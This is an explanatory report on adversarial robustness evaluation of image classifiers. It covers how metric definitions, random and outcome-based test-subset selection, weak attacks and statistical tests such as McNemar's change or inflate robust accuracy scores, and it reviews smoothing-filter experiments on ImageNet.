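# How the choice of test inputs changes adversarial robustness scores

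## What robust accuracy measures and how inputs differ

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most classifiers today are neural networks. A training algorithm adjusts a network's many numerical settings until its outputs match the labels on a large set of example pictures. These networks can be very accurate on new pictures and still give the wrong label after a carefully chosen change too small for a person to notice. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, within a stated limit, so that a model gets it wrong. A defence is anything added to a model, its training or the handling of its inputs to prevent such errors. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a model stays correct when someone alters its inputs in this way.

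The stated limit is the perturbation budget, written ε. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) counts an altered input x′ only if D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where x is the original input and D is a measure of distance. A common measure for images is the largest change to any single pixel value. With this measure, a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower every pixel value by at most 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The assumption is that such a small change cannot alter what the picture shows, so a wrong label afterwards is the model's error.

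An attack is an algorithm that searches inside the budget for an adversarial example. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes the most widely used kind, which follows the model's gradients. The attacker chooses a loss, a number that is large when the model is wrong, and computes the direction to change the pixels to raise it. The algorithm takes a small step in that direction, moves the picture back inside the budget if the step has left it, and repeats, perhaps 1,000 times. This method is called projected gradient descent, or PGD. It needs full access to the model, and evaluators normally grant it because a defence that works only while its design stays secret is of little use.

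### One result per input

Run an attack on every picture in a test set and each picture yields one result. Let $r_i = 1$ if the model labels picture $i$ correctly and the attack finds no adversarial example for it within the budget, and let $r_i = 0$ otherwise. Robust accuracy is the mean of these results over the $N$ pictures:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i$$

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. An input that the model already gets wrong has $r_i = 0$ whatever the attack does, so robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy.

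Here are ten invented pictures and two invented defences, A and B, with 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one.

| Picture | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, unaltered | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 80% |
| A, under attack | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40% |
| B, unaltered | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60% |
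| B, under attack | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40% |

Both defences have a robust accuracy of 40%, but that figure does not show which pictures each one succeeds on. A succeeds on pictures 1 to 4 and B on pictures 4 to 7, so their results differ on six of the ten.

The 0-or-1 coding also doesn't record how hard each input was to attack. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) ran PGD against an undefended network for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and found that the median image needed only three steps before the label changed. Some images can take thousands of steps, and the evaluator cannot know beforehand whether the attack will work on a given image. An image counts as 0 whether its label changes after three steps or three thousand. For more detail, researchers can measure each input's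 critical ε, the largest budget at which a given model provably stays correct on that input.

### Which inputs go in the denominator

Many papers instead report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempted inputs on which the attack succeeds. Papers still differ on whether an attempted input must be a picture that the model labels correctly before the attack, a difference that Carlini and colleagues noted in 2019.

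Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, attempt only the inputs that the model gets right to begin with. On that definition the three quantities fit together exactly:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{attack success rate})$$

For defence A, the attack succeeds on 4 of 8 pictures, so robust accuracy is 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = 40%. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) defines the success rate as the number of inputs the model gets wrong after the attack divided by all inputs, so the model's ordinary mistakes count as attack successes. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) also divides by all inputs. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) counts any change of prediction, right or wrong, and divides by all inputs.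 That rate equals one minus robust accuracy when clean accuracy is 100%, but generally not otherwise. The same ten pictures therefore give the following different rates.

| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 40% | 40% |
| Attack success rate, initially correct pictures only | 50% (4 of 8) | 33% (2 of 6) |
| Wrong labels after the attack, all pictures | 60% | 60% |
| Changed labels after the attack, all pictures | 40% to 60% | 20% to 60% |

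The last row is a range because an attack may or may not turn one wrong label into another.

In the second row, B looks clearly better than A, though it is no more accurate under attack and less accurate without one. B scores better because it gets more pictures wrong before the attack, and those pictures are not counted. The two rates also cover different sets of pictures, eight for A and six for B. Leaving out the initial mistakes is reasonable when studying attacks because, as Djilani and colleagues explain, robust accuracy mixes a model's ordinary accuracy with its resistance to attack, and only the second is of interest. But readers cannot calculate robust accuracy from the rate alone, which is one reason to report clean accuracy alongside it.

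### Three things that go by the name of variance

Papers on adversarial robustness use "variance" in three senses, only one of which refers to how a score changes with the choice of test images.

In the table above, the same model under the same attack classifies some images correctly and misclassifies others. If every image gave the same result, any subset would give the same score as the full set.

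Robust accuracy can also vary between repeated runs on the same inputs, because some defences are random. A purification defence, for example, tries to remove the perturbation by passing each image through a generative model that uses random noise, so the cleaned image is slightly different each time. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, ran three trials of one such defence on the same 60 images and got robust accuracies of 48.33%, 56.67% and 58.33%, or 29, 34 and 35 images. When they based each prediction on 50 purifications instead of one, the three trials gave 33, 34 and 35 images.

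Robustness scores can also differ between models that share a design and a training procedure but start from different random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance elements of training. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small networks to read handwritten digits. Their accuracy on clean data averaged 99.47%, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. Certified robustness, the share of inputs for which a proof rather than a failed attack shows that no adversarial example exists within the budget, varied far more. At one budget, the networks averaged 54.3% on the same 100 digits, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points.

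A random seed that produces a high-scoring network on one set of images may produce only an average one on another. When Le and Cao split their 100 inputs into halves, the networks that did well on one half also did well on the other for digits, but the link was much weaker for photographs of frost on Mars.

### Why anyone tests a subset

Attacks take a lot of computation, which makes it hard to avoid worries about subsets by testing every image. Doldo and colleagues point out that attacking the whole ImageNet test set with 1,000 steps of PGD per image takes as many runs through the network as 100 full rounds of training. Random defences take far more computation to attack, because the attacker has to average over the randomness at every step. For a diffusion-based purification defence, *ADBM* (2024) describes an attack with 200 steps, 20 random samples per step and 100 denoising stages per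 sample, or 400,000 queries of the denoising network per image. Du and colleagues put the standard evaluation of another purification defence at 13 minutes per image. At that rate, the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of very small images in ten classes, would take about 90 days.

So evaluators often test fewer inputs, the evaluation subset, and there are three ways to form one.

Researchers can choose a test subset at random. Du and colleagues picked 510 CIFAR-10 images this way and used them in all their experiments on that dataset. A random subset's score will usually differ from the full set's because of sampling error, but it isn't systematically higher or lower.

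Researchers can choose test inputs by a rule, such as taking the first 1,000 images. Le and Cao used the first 100 test inputs. A rule is easy to check and repeat, and it works much like a random draw if the order of the inputs in the file is unrelated to their difficulty.

Or they can pick it by outcome, choosing which inputs to report once they have seen, or can predict, how a defence does on them. Someone who has the table of ten pictures can keep pictures 1 to 5 and report 80% for A against 40% for B, or keep 4 to 8 and report 20% for A against 80% for B. Every individual result would be true. Pictures 1 to 5 are also "the first five", so a reader cannot tell from the list of inputs alone which method someone used to choose them. The reader also needs to know whether they fixed the rule before the results were in.

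Dropping the images that a model already misclassifies is a mild form of selection by outcome, and is sometimes sensible. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) reports an extra experiment on only the 327 images that all 18 of the tested ImageNet models labelled correctly, so that every model faced the same images and started with no errors. The trends matched those of the main results. But images that 18 different models all get right are probably easier than average, so a robustness score on them should not be treated as a score for the whole test set.

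### Weak attacks inflate scores too

A weak attack, like a favourable subset of inputs, can inflate a robust accuracy score. When an attack finds nothing, either no adversarial example exists within the budget or the attack was too weak to find it. Checking every permitted change to an image is generally computationally infeasible, so a score from an attack is only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a better attack may lower it. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), for example, reports that a model with 86.81% clean accuracy scores 81.81% under an attack that uses only the model's outputs and 76.10% under PGD, and acknowledges that stronger attacks may lower the score further.

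Sometimes a new attack removes almost all of a defence's measured robustness. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen published defences they examined. One defence had replaced a standard part of the network with a function that has many sudden jumps, which made the gradients useless for guiding an attack. The researchers estimated a smoothed gradient from 20,000 small random changes to the picture and ran 100 steps of PGD, which reduced accuracy from 50.0% to 0.16%.

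Experiments by Du and colleagues separate the effect of approximating the gradient from the effect of choosing different test images. One diffusion-based defence had a published robust accuracy of 70.64%, measured with an attack that approximated the gradient. Their own attack computes the gradient exactly and lowered the score to 42.75%. Different test images could explain some of that drop. They ruled out this explanation for another defence by running an approximate and an exact attack on the same 510 images. Robust accuracy was 49.80% (254 images) under the approximate attack and 6.08% (31 images) under the exact one.

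In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) introduced a test for weak attacks. For each test image, they replace the defended network's last layer with one trained to tell points well inside the perturbation budget from points on its edge. This guarantees that adversarial examples exist. They then run the defence's original attack on the modified network. If the attack misses these examples, its failure on the real defence is poor evidence of robustness. The original evaluations of 11 out of 13 published defences failed the test. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) later re-examined a single defence and found that its original attack passed the test in only 60% of cases.

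Testing more pictures does not correct for an attack that fails because the defence scrambles the gradients it relies on. Such a defence tends to scramble them on every picture, so running the attack on all 10,000 gives a precise estimate of accuracy against that weakened attack, not of robust accuracy. With a fixed amount of computing time, testing more pictures also means attacking each one less thoroughly.

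## How far a subset can move a score in theory

Suppose the attack is strong enough that every test input has a fixed result, so only the choice of inputs can change the score. An invented defence, A, succeeds on 6,000 of 10,000 test inputs, which is a robust accuracy of 60%. A random sample of 1,000 from the 10,000 inputs will usually score within three points of 60%. Someone who already knows the results can pick 1,000 inputs that give any score from 0% to 100%. The figures for invented defences from here on were calculated for this report from the formulas and are not results from a study.

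### One random subset

Draw one input at random from the full set. Its result is 1 with probability $p$, the robust accuracy, and 0 with probability $1-p$. The variance, which is the average squared distance of the result from its mean, is

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

The mean of $n$ independent draws has this variance divided by $n$. The square root of that is the standard error, the typical gap between the subset's score and $p$:

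$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The University of Auckland's *The Sample Proportion and the Central Limit Theorem* derives the formula in the same way, by treating a proportion as the mean of a list of 0s and 1s. When $n$ is large, about 95% of random subsets score within 1.96 standard errors of $p$. That distance is the 95% margin. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a guide to the statistics of language-model tests, recommends printing the standard error beside every score.

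Evaluators don't normally test the same input twice, so the draws are not quite independent. Once the subset holds an input on which A succeeds, slightly fewer such inputs remain for the next draw. Each pair of draws therefore has a small negative covariance $c$, where covariance is a measure of how far two quantities move together. A subset that contains all $N$ inputs pins down its size. Such a subset always scores exactly $p$, so the variance of its total must be zero. Hence $N p(1-p) + N(N-1)c = 0$, and $c = -p(1-p)/(N-1)$. Including these covariances for a subset of $n$ inputs gives

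$$\text{Var} = \frac{p(1-p)}{n} \times \frac{N-n}{N-1}$$

*Sampling from Finite Populations*, a University of British Columbia lecture, bases its proof on the same covariance. The last factor is the finite-population correction. By the rule of thumb in the Auckland notes, it hardly matters when the subset is less than a tenth of the full set.

| Inputs drawn (p = 0.6) | 95% margin before the correction | 95% margin as part of a 10,000-input set |
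|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±13.6 points | ±13.5 points |
| 100 | ±9.6 | ±9.6 |
| 512 | ±4.2 | ±4.1 |
| 1,000 | ±3.0 | ±2.9 |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 | 0 |

Which column applies depends on the claim. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* separates accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. An evaluator who tests 1,000 images and wants to estimate the score on all 10,000 needs the right-hand column. For a claim about images of this kind in general, the 10,000 are themselves a sample, and a margin of one point remains even after testing all of them. The general claim also assumes, as Miller states openly, that the benchmark's items are a random draw from a larger unseen population. Estimating the score on a fixed test set from a random subset of it doesn't require that assumption.

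The figures in the first two rows are rough. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that error bars based on the normal curve are usually much too small for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. The problem is worst for scores near 0% and 100%. Suppose a defence has a true robust accuracy of 5%. A random 50 inputs then have about an 8% chance of producing a score of 0%, and the normal-curve formula would give that score a standard error of zero, as if it were exact. The Wilson interval, one alternative, gives a range of 0% to 7.1% for the same result. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) includes it in a software library for comparing test results.

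Nothing in the formula refers to how much inputs differ in difficulty, which may seem odd. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance in a way that explains it. Suppose a defence is partly random, as language models usually are when they answer, and succeeds on input $i$ with probability $p_i$. Then

$$p(1-p) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i-p)^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)$$

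The first term on the right comes from differences between inputs, and the second comes from randomness in the defence's output. Defence A always succeeds on 6,000 inputs and always fails on 4,000, so its first term is 0.24 and its second is zero. A hypothetical defence C succeeds with 60% probability on each input, so its first term is zero and its second is 0.24. On 1,000 randomly chosen inputs, each attacked once, both defences' scores have a standard error of about 1.5 points.

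Anyone who knows A's results can pick 1,000 inputs on which it succeeds every time. With C, they could pick 1,000 inputs that happened to succeed in one run, but a fresh run on the same inputs would score about 60% again. Lasting differences between inputs therefore let an informed chooser shift the score, but they don't increase the error of an independent random draw, which depends only on $p$ and $n$.

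### Drawing by class

The standard error above holds only if each input is drawn separately. Suppose the 10,000 images fall into ten classes of 1,000, and A scores 75% on each of five classes and 45% on each of the other five. An evaluator who picks one class at random and tests all of it gets either 75% or 45%. Both are 15 points from A's true score of 60%, whereas the standard error for 1,000 separately drawn images would be 1.5 points.

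Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, the factor by which drawing in groups multiplies the variance. Let $m$ be the number of inputs drawn per group and $\rho$ the correlation between the results of two inputs in the same group. The total for one group then has $m$ variances and $m(m-1)$ covariances, each $\rho$ times as large as a variance, so

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

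In the example, the variance between classes is $0.15^2 = 0.0225$ out of a total of 0.24, so $\rho$ is only about 0.09. But when groups are large, even a weak resemblance within them can greatly increase the standard error. With 1,000 images from one class, the design effect is about 95, so the standard error is almost ten times as large ($\sqrt{95}$), and the images give about as much precision as 11 drawn independently at random.

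Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested subsets of GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems in which many problems share a template. Qiu held the number of problems at 100 and cut the number of templates from 100 to 10. The standard deviation of a language model's score over repeated draws rose from 2.65 to 9.24 points. Error bars that treated the problems as independent stayed about as wide, so the share of nominal 95% intervals that contained the full pool's score fell from 99% to 51%. The textbook design effect underpredicted the increase by 13 to 21%, because the 100-template baseline sampled much of a small pool, which reduced its error. Only a version of the formula with finite-population terms accounted for this. Miller found a similar problem on DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, where standard errors that accounted for the grouping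 were about three times the naive ones.

An evaluator can reduce the standard error by stratifying the sample. In the example, this means drawing 100 images at random from each class, which fixes the mix of classes and removes the variance between them. Only the average variance within a class, 0.2175, remains, and the standard error at 1,000 images falls from 1.55 to 1.47 points. The gain is small because most of the variance is between images of the same class.

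Qiu sorted the 500 maths problems in MATH-500 into 35 groups by subject and level. When each draw took every problem from 12 of the groups, nominal 95% intervals covered the target only 58% of the time. When each draw kept the mix of groups fixed, they covered it 99% of the time. The gain was modest on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. Scores on 40 random tasks had a standard deviation of 7.1 points, and reweighting the results by task difficulty lowered it to about 5.5. Difficulty is a better basis for the groups than topic if the evaluator has some measure of it from other models.

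### The best of several random subsets

Choosing a subset at random prevents bias only if the researcher reports its score whatever it turns out to be. Suppose A's robust accuracy is 60%, and someone draws 20 independent random subsets of 500 inputs, tests A on each and publishes the highest score. Each score has a standard error of 2.19 points. The largest of 20 independent draws from a normal curve is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the published score is on average about 64%, or 4 points too high.

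| Random subsets of 500 tried | Expected gain from keeping the best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 4.1 |
| 100 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 | 7.1 |

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) applies the same reasoning to Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by people's votes between two answers. If a company enters $K$ identical versions of a model and keeps the best score, the paper puts the expected gain at $\sqrt{2\ln K}$ standard errors. This is actually an upper bound. For 20 tries, it gives 2.45 standard errors (5.4 points in the example), while the expected gain is 1.87 (4.1 points).

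Either way, the gain grows slowly with the number of tries. Going from 20 tries to 1,000 adds only 3 points. Luck alone is very unlikely to produce the extreme scores that someone could get by choosing the inputs deliberately, since the chance that 500 independent draws would all be successes is about 1 in $10^{111}$.

The bias arises even when nobody hides any results. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) points out that it affects even a fixed list of models, each tested once on the same fresh tasks, because a model can rank highly through luck as well as ability. Likewise, if a paper tests ten defences on one random subset and puts the winner's score in its abstract, that score is probably somewhat too high.

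When readers don't know how many versions of a language model were tried, they can use the method in Yang and Chen (2026), *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, to calculate how many a published lead could survive. The calculation requires an assumption about how closely the hidden versions' scores move together. Yang and Chen also audited 394 claims that a model on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, beats the one just below it, and found that 391 lacked statistical support even before allowing for hidden versions.

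### Choosing inputs by their results

A researcher who can see the result for each input can choose a subset to get a high or low score instead of relying on chance. If a defence succeeds on $k$ of the $N$ inputs, the researcher can get a score of 100% on a subset of any size up to $k$ by choosing only successes. Researchers have reached this score on chosen subsets with real defences. A subset of $n$ inputs with $n > k$ must contain some failures, so its highest possible score is $k/n$. To get the lowest score, the researcher chooses from the $N-k$ failures first and adds successes only if $n > N-k$.

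| Inputs kept, out of 10,000 | Lowest score by choice | Highest score by choice | 95% of random subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0% | 100% | 57.1% to 62.9% |
| 5,000 | 20% | 100% | 59.0% to 61.0% |
| 8,000 | 50% | 75% | 59.5% to 60.5% |
| 9,500 | 57.9% | 63.2% | 59.8% to 60.2% |

A large subset is strong evidence of the full score only if it was chosen at random. At 8,000 inputs, a random subset almost always scores within half a point of the full set, while one picked to raise the score can be 15 points too high. Dropping $d$ failures raises the score by $p \times d/(N-d)$, so leaving out just 1% of the inputs, all of them failures, adds about 0.6 points. Published defences often differ by no more than that.

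### Changing the order of two defences

Comparisons are easier to overturn than single scores. Let a second invented defence, B, succeed on 6,200 of the same 10,000 inputs.

| | B succeeds | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 5,500 | 500 | 6,000 |
| A fails | 700 | 3,300 | 4,000 |
| Total | 6,200 | 3,800 | 10,000 |

B leads by 62% to 60%. Only the 1,200 discordant inputs, on which one defence succeeds and the other fails, contribute to that lead. Someone who prefers A can drop 500 of the 700 inputs on which only B succeeds. On the remaining 9,500 inputs, 95% of the set, A succeeds on 6,000 and B on 5,700, so A leads by 63.2% to 60.0%. A reader who saw only the size of the subset would have little reason to object.

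A smaller subset can move the scores further. For example, if a subset of 5,000 inputs contains the 500 on which only A succeeds and 4,500 on which both succeed, A scores 100% and B scores 90%.

The general limit follows from counting. Write $W_A$ for the number of inputs in the full set on which only A succeeds, and $W_B$ for the number on which only B does. If a subset of $n$ inputs contains $a$ of the first kind and $b$ of the second, A's lead on it is $(a-b)/n$, since every other input adds equally to both scores. The best a chooser can do is to make $a$ as large and $b$ as small as possible, so

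$$\text{A's lead} \le \frac{W_A}{n}$$

A chooser can reach this limit whenever $n$ lies between $W_A$ and $N - W_B$, here between 500 and 9,300. Below 500 inputs the subset can consist entirely of inputs on which only A succeeds, and the lead can be the full 100 points. Above 9,300 there is no longer room to leave out all of B's wins. A chooser who drops $d$ of them, with $d$ at most 700, then gets a lead of

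$$\frac{d - (W_B - W_A)}{N - d}$$

B is ahead by 200 inputs, so dropping 200 gives a tie and dropping 201, about 2% of the test set, puts A ahead.

Readers cannot work out this limit from the two headline scores. Scores of 60% and 62% are possible with $W_A = 0$ and $W_B = 200$, where B succeeds on every input that A does, so no subset can put A ahead. The same scores are also possible with $W_A = 3{,}800$ and $W_B = 4{,}000$, where a subset of 3,800 inputs gives A 100% and B 0%. For equally close scores, the choice of subset can therefore change the comparison far more when the two defences fail on different inputs than when they fail on the same ones.

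Removing a small amount of data can also change results in other fields. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (2020) describes results from prominent economics studies that flip when less than 1% of the data is removed, including some with small standard errors. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) reports that removing two votes from Chatbot Arena, 0.003% of the total, changed the top-ranked model. Both votes had gone against the model that then took first place. A small standard error doesn't rule out such changes because it limits only the likely effect of random omissions, and these omissions were not random.

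### Testing a difference on the same inputs

Back with honest random subsets, a comparison on the same inputs is more precise than the two separate scores suggest. For each input, subtract B's result from A's. The difference is 1 if only A succeeds, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise. Let $q_A = W_A/N$ and $q_B = W_B/N$. The mean difference is $q_A - q_B$, and the mean of its square is $q_A + q_B$, because both 1 and −1 have a square of 1. So, as Wang also derives,

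$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{q_A + q_B - (q_A - q_B)^2}{n}}$$

For a random 1,000 inputs from the table this is $\sqrt{(0.12 - 0.0004)/1000}$, or about 1.1 points. If each defence had its own separate random 1,000 inputs, the variances of the two scores would add up:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{unpaired}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.62 \times 0.38}{1000}} \approx 2.2 \text{ points}$$

The paired comparison is twice as precise because A and B mostly succeed and fail on the same inputs. A subset with too many hard inputs lowers both scores, and most of that error cancels in the difference. How much cancels depends on the pair. Wang compared language models in more than 100,000 pairs and found that the variance of the paired difference is typically about as large as the variance of one model's score. By that rule the standard error here would be about 1.5 points, but it is smaller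 because the invented defences agree more often than Wang's typical pair.

Pairing reduces the number of inputs a study needs. Under Miller's formula, a test at the usual 5% level needs roughly $7.85 \times \text{variance}/\delta^2$ inputs to detect a true difference $\delta$ in 80% of attempts. Detecting B's lead of 2 points takes about 2,350 inputs in a paired study and about 9,300 for each defence in an unpaired one.

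Even in a paired comparison, the margin of error is large relative to a two-point lead. At 500 inputs the paired standard error is about 1.5 points, and about 9% of random subsets would put A ahead. Without inspecting any inputs, someone who drew 20 subsets and compared the scores on each would have a better than 80% chance of finding at least one with A ahead.

McNemar's test asks whether a lead of this kind could easily be chance. It uses only the discordant inputs. If neither defence were really better, each discordant input would be as likely to favour A as B, like a fair coin. Let $w_A$ and $w_B$ now be the counts in the tested subset. The number of standard deviations by which the result departs from an even split is

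$$z = \frac{w_A - w_B}{\sqrt{w_A + w_B}}$$

The square of $z$ is McNemar's statistic, which gives a p-value, the probability of a split at least this uneven if the coin were fair. For small counts, computing this probability exactly is better, and Chandrahas's library does so when there are fewer than 25 discordant inputs. A comparison with five or fewer discordant inputs cannot reach the 5% level, because even a five-to-zero split has a p-value of 6.25%.

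A typical random 1,000 inputs from the table would contain 50 on which only A succeeds and 70 on which only B does. That gives a $z$ of −1.8 and a p-value of about 7%, so the evidence for B is suggestive at best. On all 10,000 inputs, with counts of 500 and 700, $z$ is −5.8 and the p-value is below one in a hundred million. This p-value is for judging whether B's advantage extends to other inputs of the same kind. No test is needed for the 10,000 themselves, because B succeeds on 200 more of them than A does.

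On the chosen 9,500, the counts are 500 for A and 200 for B, so the same test gives $z$ = +11.3 and a p-value below $10^{-28}$, which overwhelmingly favours the wrong defence. The calculation is correct, but the p-value is valid only if nobody selected inputs by their results, and here someone removed 500 of B's wins because they were B's wins. Selection can also produce a significant result when there is no real difference between the defences. If each defence had 600 wins of its own, dropping 100 of B's, 1% of the test set, would give a p-value of 0.003. Confidence intervals and any other tests that treat such a subset as a random sample fail for the same reason.

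Statisticians can correct for repeated tries if they know how many there were. Chandrahas applies such a correction to every comparison someone ran, including unreported ones. In a published table of nine language models, 3 of the 8 gaps between neighbouring models were no longer significant after a correction for all 36 possible pairs. The simplest correction multiplies the p-value by the number of tries, which is workable if a researcher drew 20 random subsets and reports doing so. But a researcher who chooses inputs by their outcomes has in effect searched every possible subset. There are more than $10^{860}$ ways to leave 500 inputs out of 10,000, so even a p-value of $10^{-28}$ would not be significant after this correction.

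## Experiments with deliberately chosen subsets

Two research groups have deliberately chosen test images to see how much the scores of real defences would change. Tang, Fan and Yezzi (2019), in *An Adaptive View of Adversarial Robustness from Test-time Smoothing Defense*, picked subsets of more than 20,000 images on which a filter of their choice scored 100%. Pestana, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Defense-friendly Images in Adversarial Attacks*, collected about a million photographs and kept the few that were hard to attack. Some of the resulting scores were bound to be high because the researchers had selected images that would produce high scores. The scores of defences and networks that were not used to select the images are more informative.

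### Smoothing filters on ImageNet

Tang and colleagues tested filters that smooth an image before the classifier labels it. Adversarial changes often look like fine noise, and averaging neighbouring pixels removes noise. A mean filter replaces each pixel with the average of its surroundings. A bilateral filter gives less weight to neighbours of a very different colour, which keeps edges sharp. Anisotropic diffusion smooths in many small rounds, with less smoothing near edges. None of the three requires retraining the network, so researchers call them test-time defences.

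The researchers attacked ResNet-152, a standard ImageNet classifier, on the 39,156 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images that it labels correctly. They used 20 steps of PGD at ε = 0.01 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale, so each pixel value could change by up to about 2.5 on the 0-to-255 scale. They saved the altered images, ran the same files through each of seven filters and checked whether the network then gave the right label. They tuned each filter on these same images and continued with the best four.

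At its best fixed setting, anisotropic diffusion restored the correct label for 72.2% of the images. Its accuracy on individual classes ranged from below 20% to almost 100%. The 1,000 classes average about 39 of these images each, so a class's accuracy has a standard error of roughly 7 points. That is too small to explain a class below 20%, unless the class had only a few images left, but it probably helps explain some of the scores near 100%.

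Because of the spread, the researchers tested whether they could find a large set of images on which a filter of their choice would score best. They took one filter and kept only the attacked images that the network labelled correctly after filtering. They then selected those on which the network was most confident, more than 20,000 images. They repeated this for two more filters and scored every filter on every subset.

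| Images chosen for | Anisotropic diffusion | Bilateral filter | Mean filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anisotropic diffusion | 100% | 88.5% | 93.8% |
| Bilateral filter | 92.8% | 100% | 93.8% |
| Mean filter | 93.6% | 89.3% | 100% |

On its own subset, each filter leads the others by about 6 to 11 points.

The 100% scores were certain in advance. Anisotropic diffusion succeeded on 72.2% of 39,156 images, or about 28,270, and any subset of those images scores 100%, as the general bound in the previous section implies. A 20,000-image subset with a 100% score exists for any filter that succeeds on a little over half of the images. Tang and colleagues also ran the attack at ε = 0.05, where anisotropic diffusion succeeded on 55.5% of the images, or about 21,700, so they could have built such a subset there too.

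The other six scores in the table are real measurements. Anisotropic diffusion scored 72.2% on all the images but about 93% on the subsets chosen for the other two filters. The images that one filter repairs with high confidence are therefore mostly ones that the others can repair too. A researcher who picked images to suit one defence would also raise the scores of the other defences, and readers would probably not suspect selection if every method did well.

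Selecting images by which filter failed on them could have produced far larger leads. On the first subset, the bilateral filter failed on 11.5% of more than 20,000 images, so there are at least 2,300 images that anisotropic diffusion repairs and the bilateral filter does not. On the second subset, anisotropic diffusion failed on 7.2%, or at least 1,440 images that the bilateral filter repairs. Testing on only the 2,300 would have given anisotropic diffusion 100% and the bilateral filter 0%, and testing on only the 1,440 would have reversed those scores. Tang and colleagues got smaller leads because they sorted images by confidence instead.

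In another experiment in the same paper, the researchers raised the number of attack steps from 1 to 100 and plotted each filter's accuracy. At 50 steps, they switched from the full test set to 5,000 images to save computing time, and they note a bump in the curves there. A random 5,000 images would usually score within about 1.2 points of the full set, so small shifts are expected even when nobody is trying to influence the result.

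Choosing a defence's settings image by image has a similar effect to choosing the images. For each image, Tang and colleagues recorded the smallest number of smoothing rounds, up to 30, that restored the correct label. Using that number for each image would raise accuracy from 72.2% to 83.6% at ε = 0.01 and from 55.5% to 70.1% at ε = 0.05. They present these figures as upper bounds because choosing the number this way requires knowing the correct label beforehand.

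### Attacks that ignore the filter

A serious objection to all of these scores is that the attack images were made against the undefended network, with full knowledge of ResNet-152 but none of the filter. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, would include the filter in its search and look for changes that survive smoothing. The 72.2% is therefore the share of images that the filter repairs when the attacker doesn't expect it, which is a much weaker property than robust accuracy.

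The curves with varying attack steps suggest the same problem. With a filter in place, accuracy fell and then rose again as the attack took more steps. An attacker aiming at the filtered network should not do worse with more steps, since they could go back to an earlier version of the image. A smaller doubt is that the researchers saved the PGD images as JPEG files. JPEG compression is itself a known test-time defence, so it may have removed some of the perturbation before any filter did.

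The selection result still holds despite this objection, because it depends only on a list of successes and failures, whatever attack produced the list. A stronger attack would shrink the subsets, though, because it would leave fewer successes to choose from. If an adaptive attack left anisotropic diffusion correct on only 5% of its images, a subset on which it scores 100% could contain at most about 1,960 images.

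Pestana, Akhtar and colleagues (2020) describe the opposite case, in which there are almost no successes to choose from, in *Adversarial Perturbations Prevail in the Y-Channel of the YCbCr Color Space*. They drew five random sets of 5,000 ImageNet validation images and found a sixth set, which they called "Best", on which undefended networks did unusually well. ResNet-50, a smaller relative of ResNet-152, labelled 75 to 77% of the unaltered images correctly in the random sets and 96.9% in the Best set. Under a weak, single-step attack, its accuracy was 7 to 8% on the random sets and 18.4% on the Best set. Under PGD, it was at most 0.1% on all six. They decided that the Best set would misrepresent ImageNet and used a random set to test their own defence. But they had trained that defence on 40,000 of the same 50,000 validation images, and they don't explain whether the test images were among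 them, which choosing the test set at random would not prevent.

### What adaptive attacks did to similar defences

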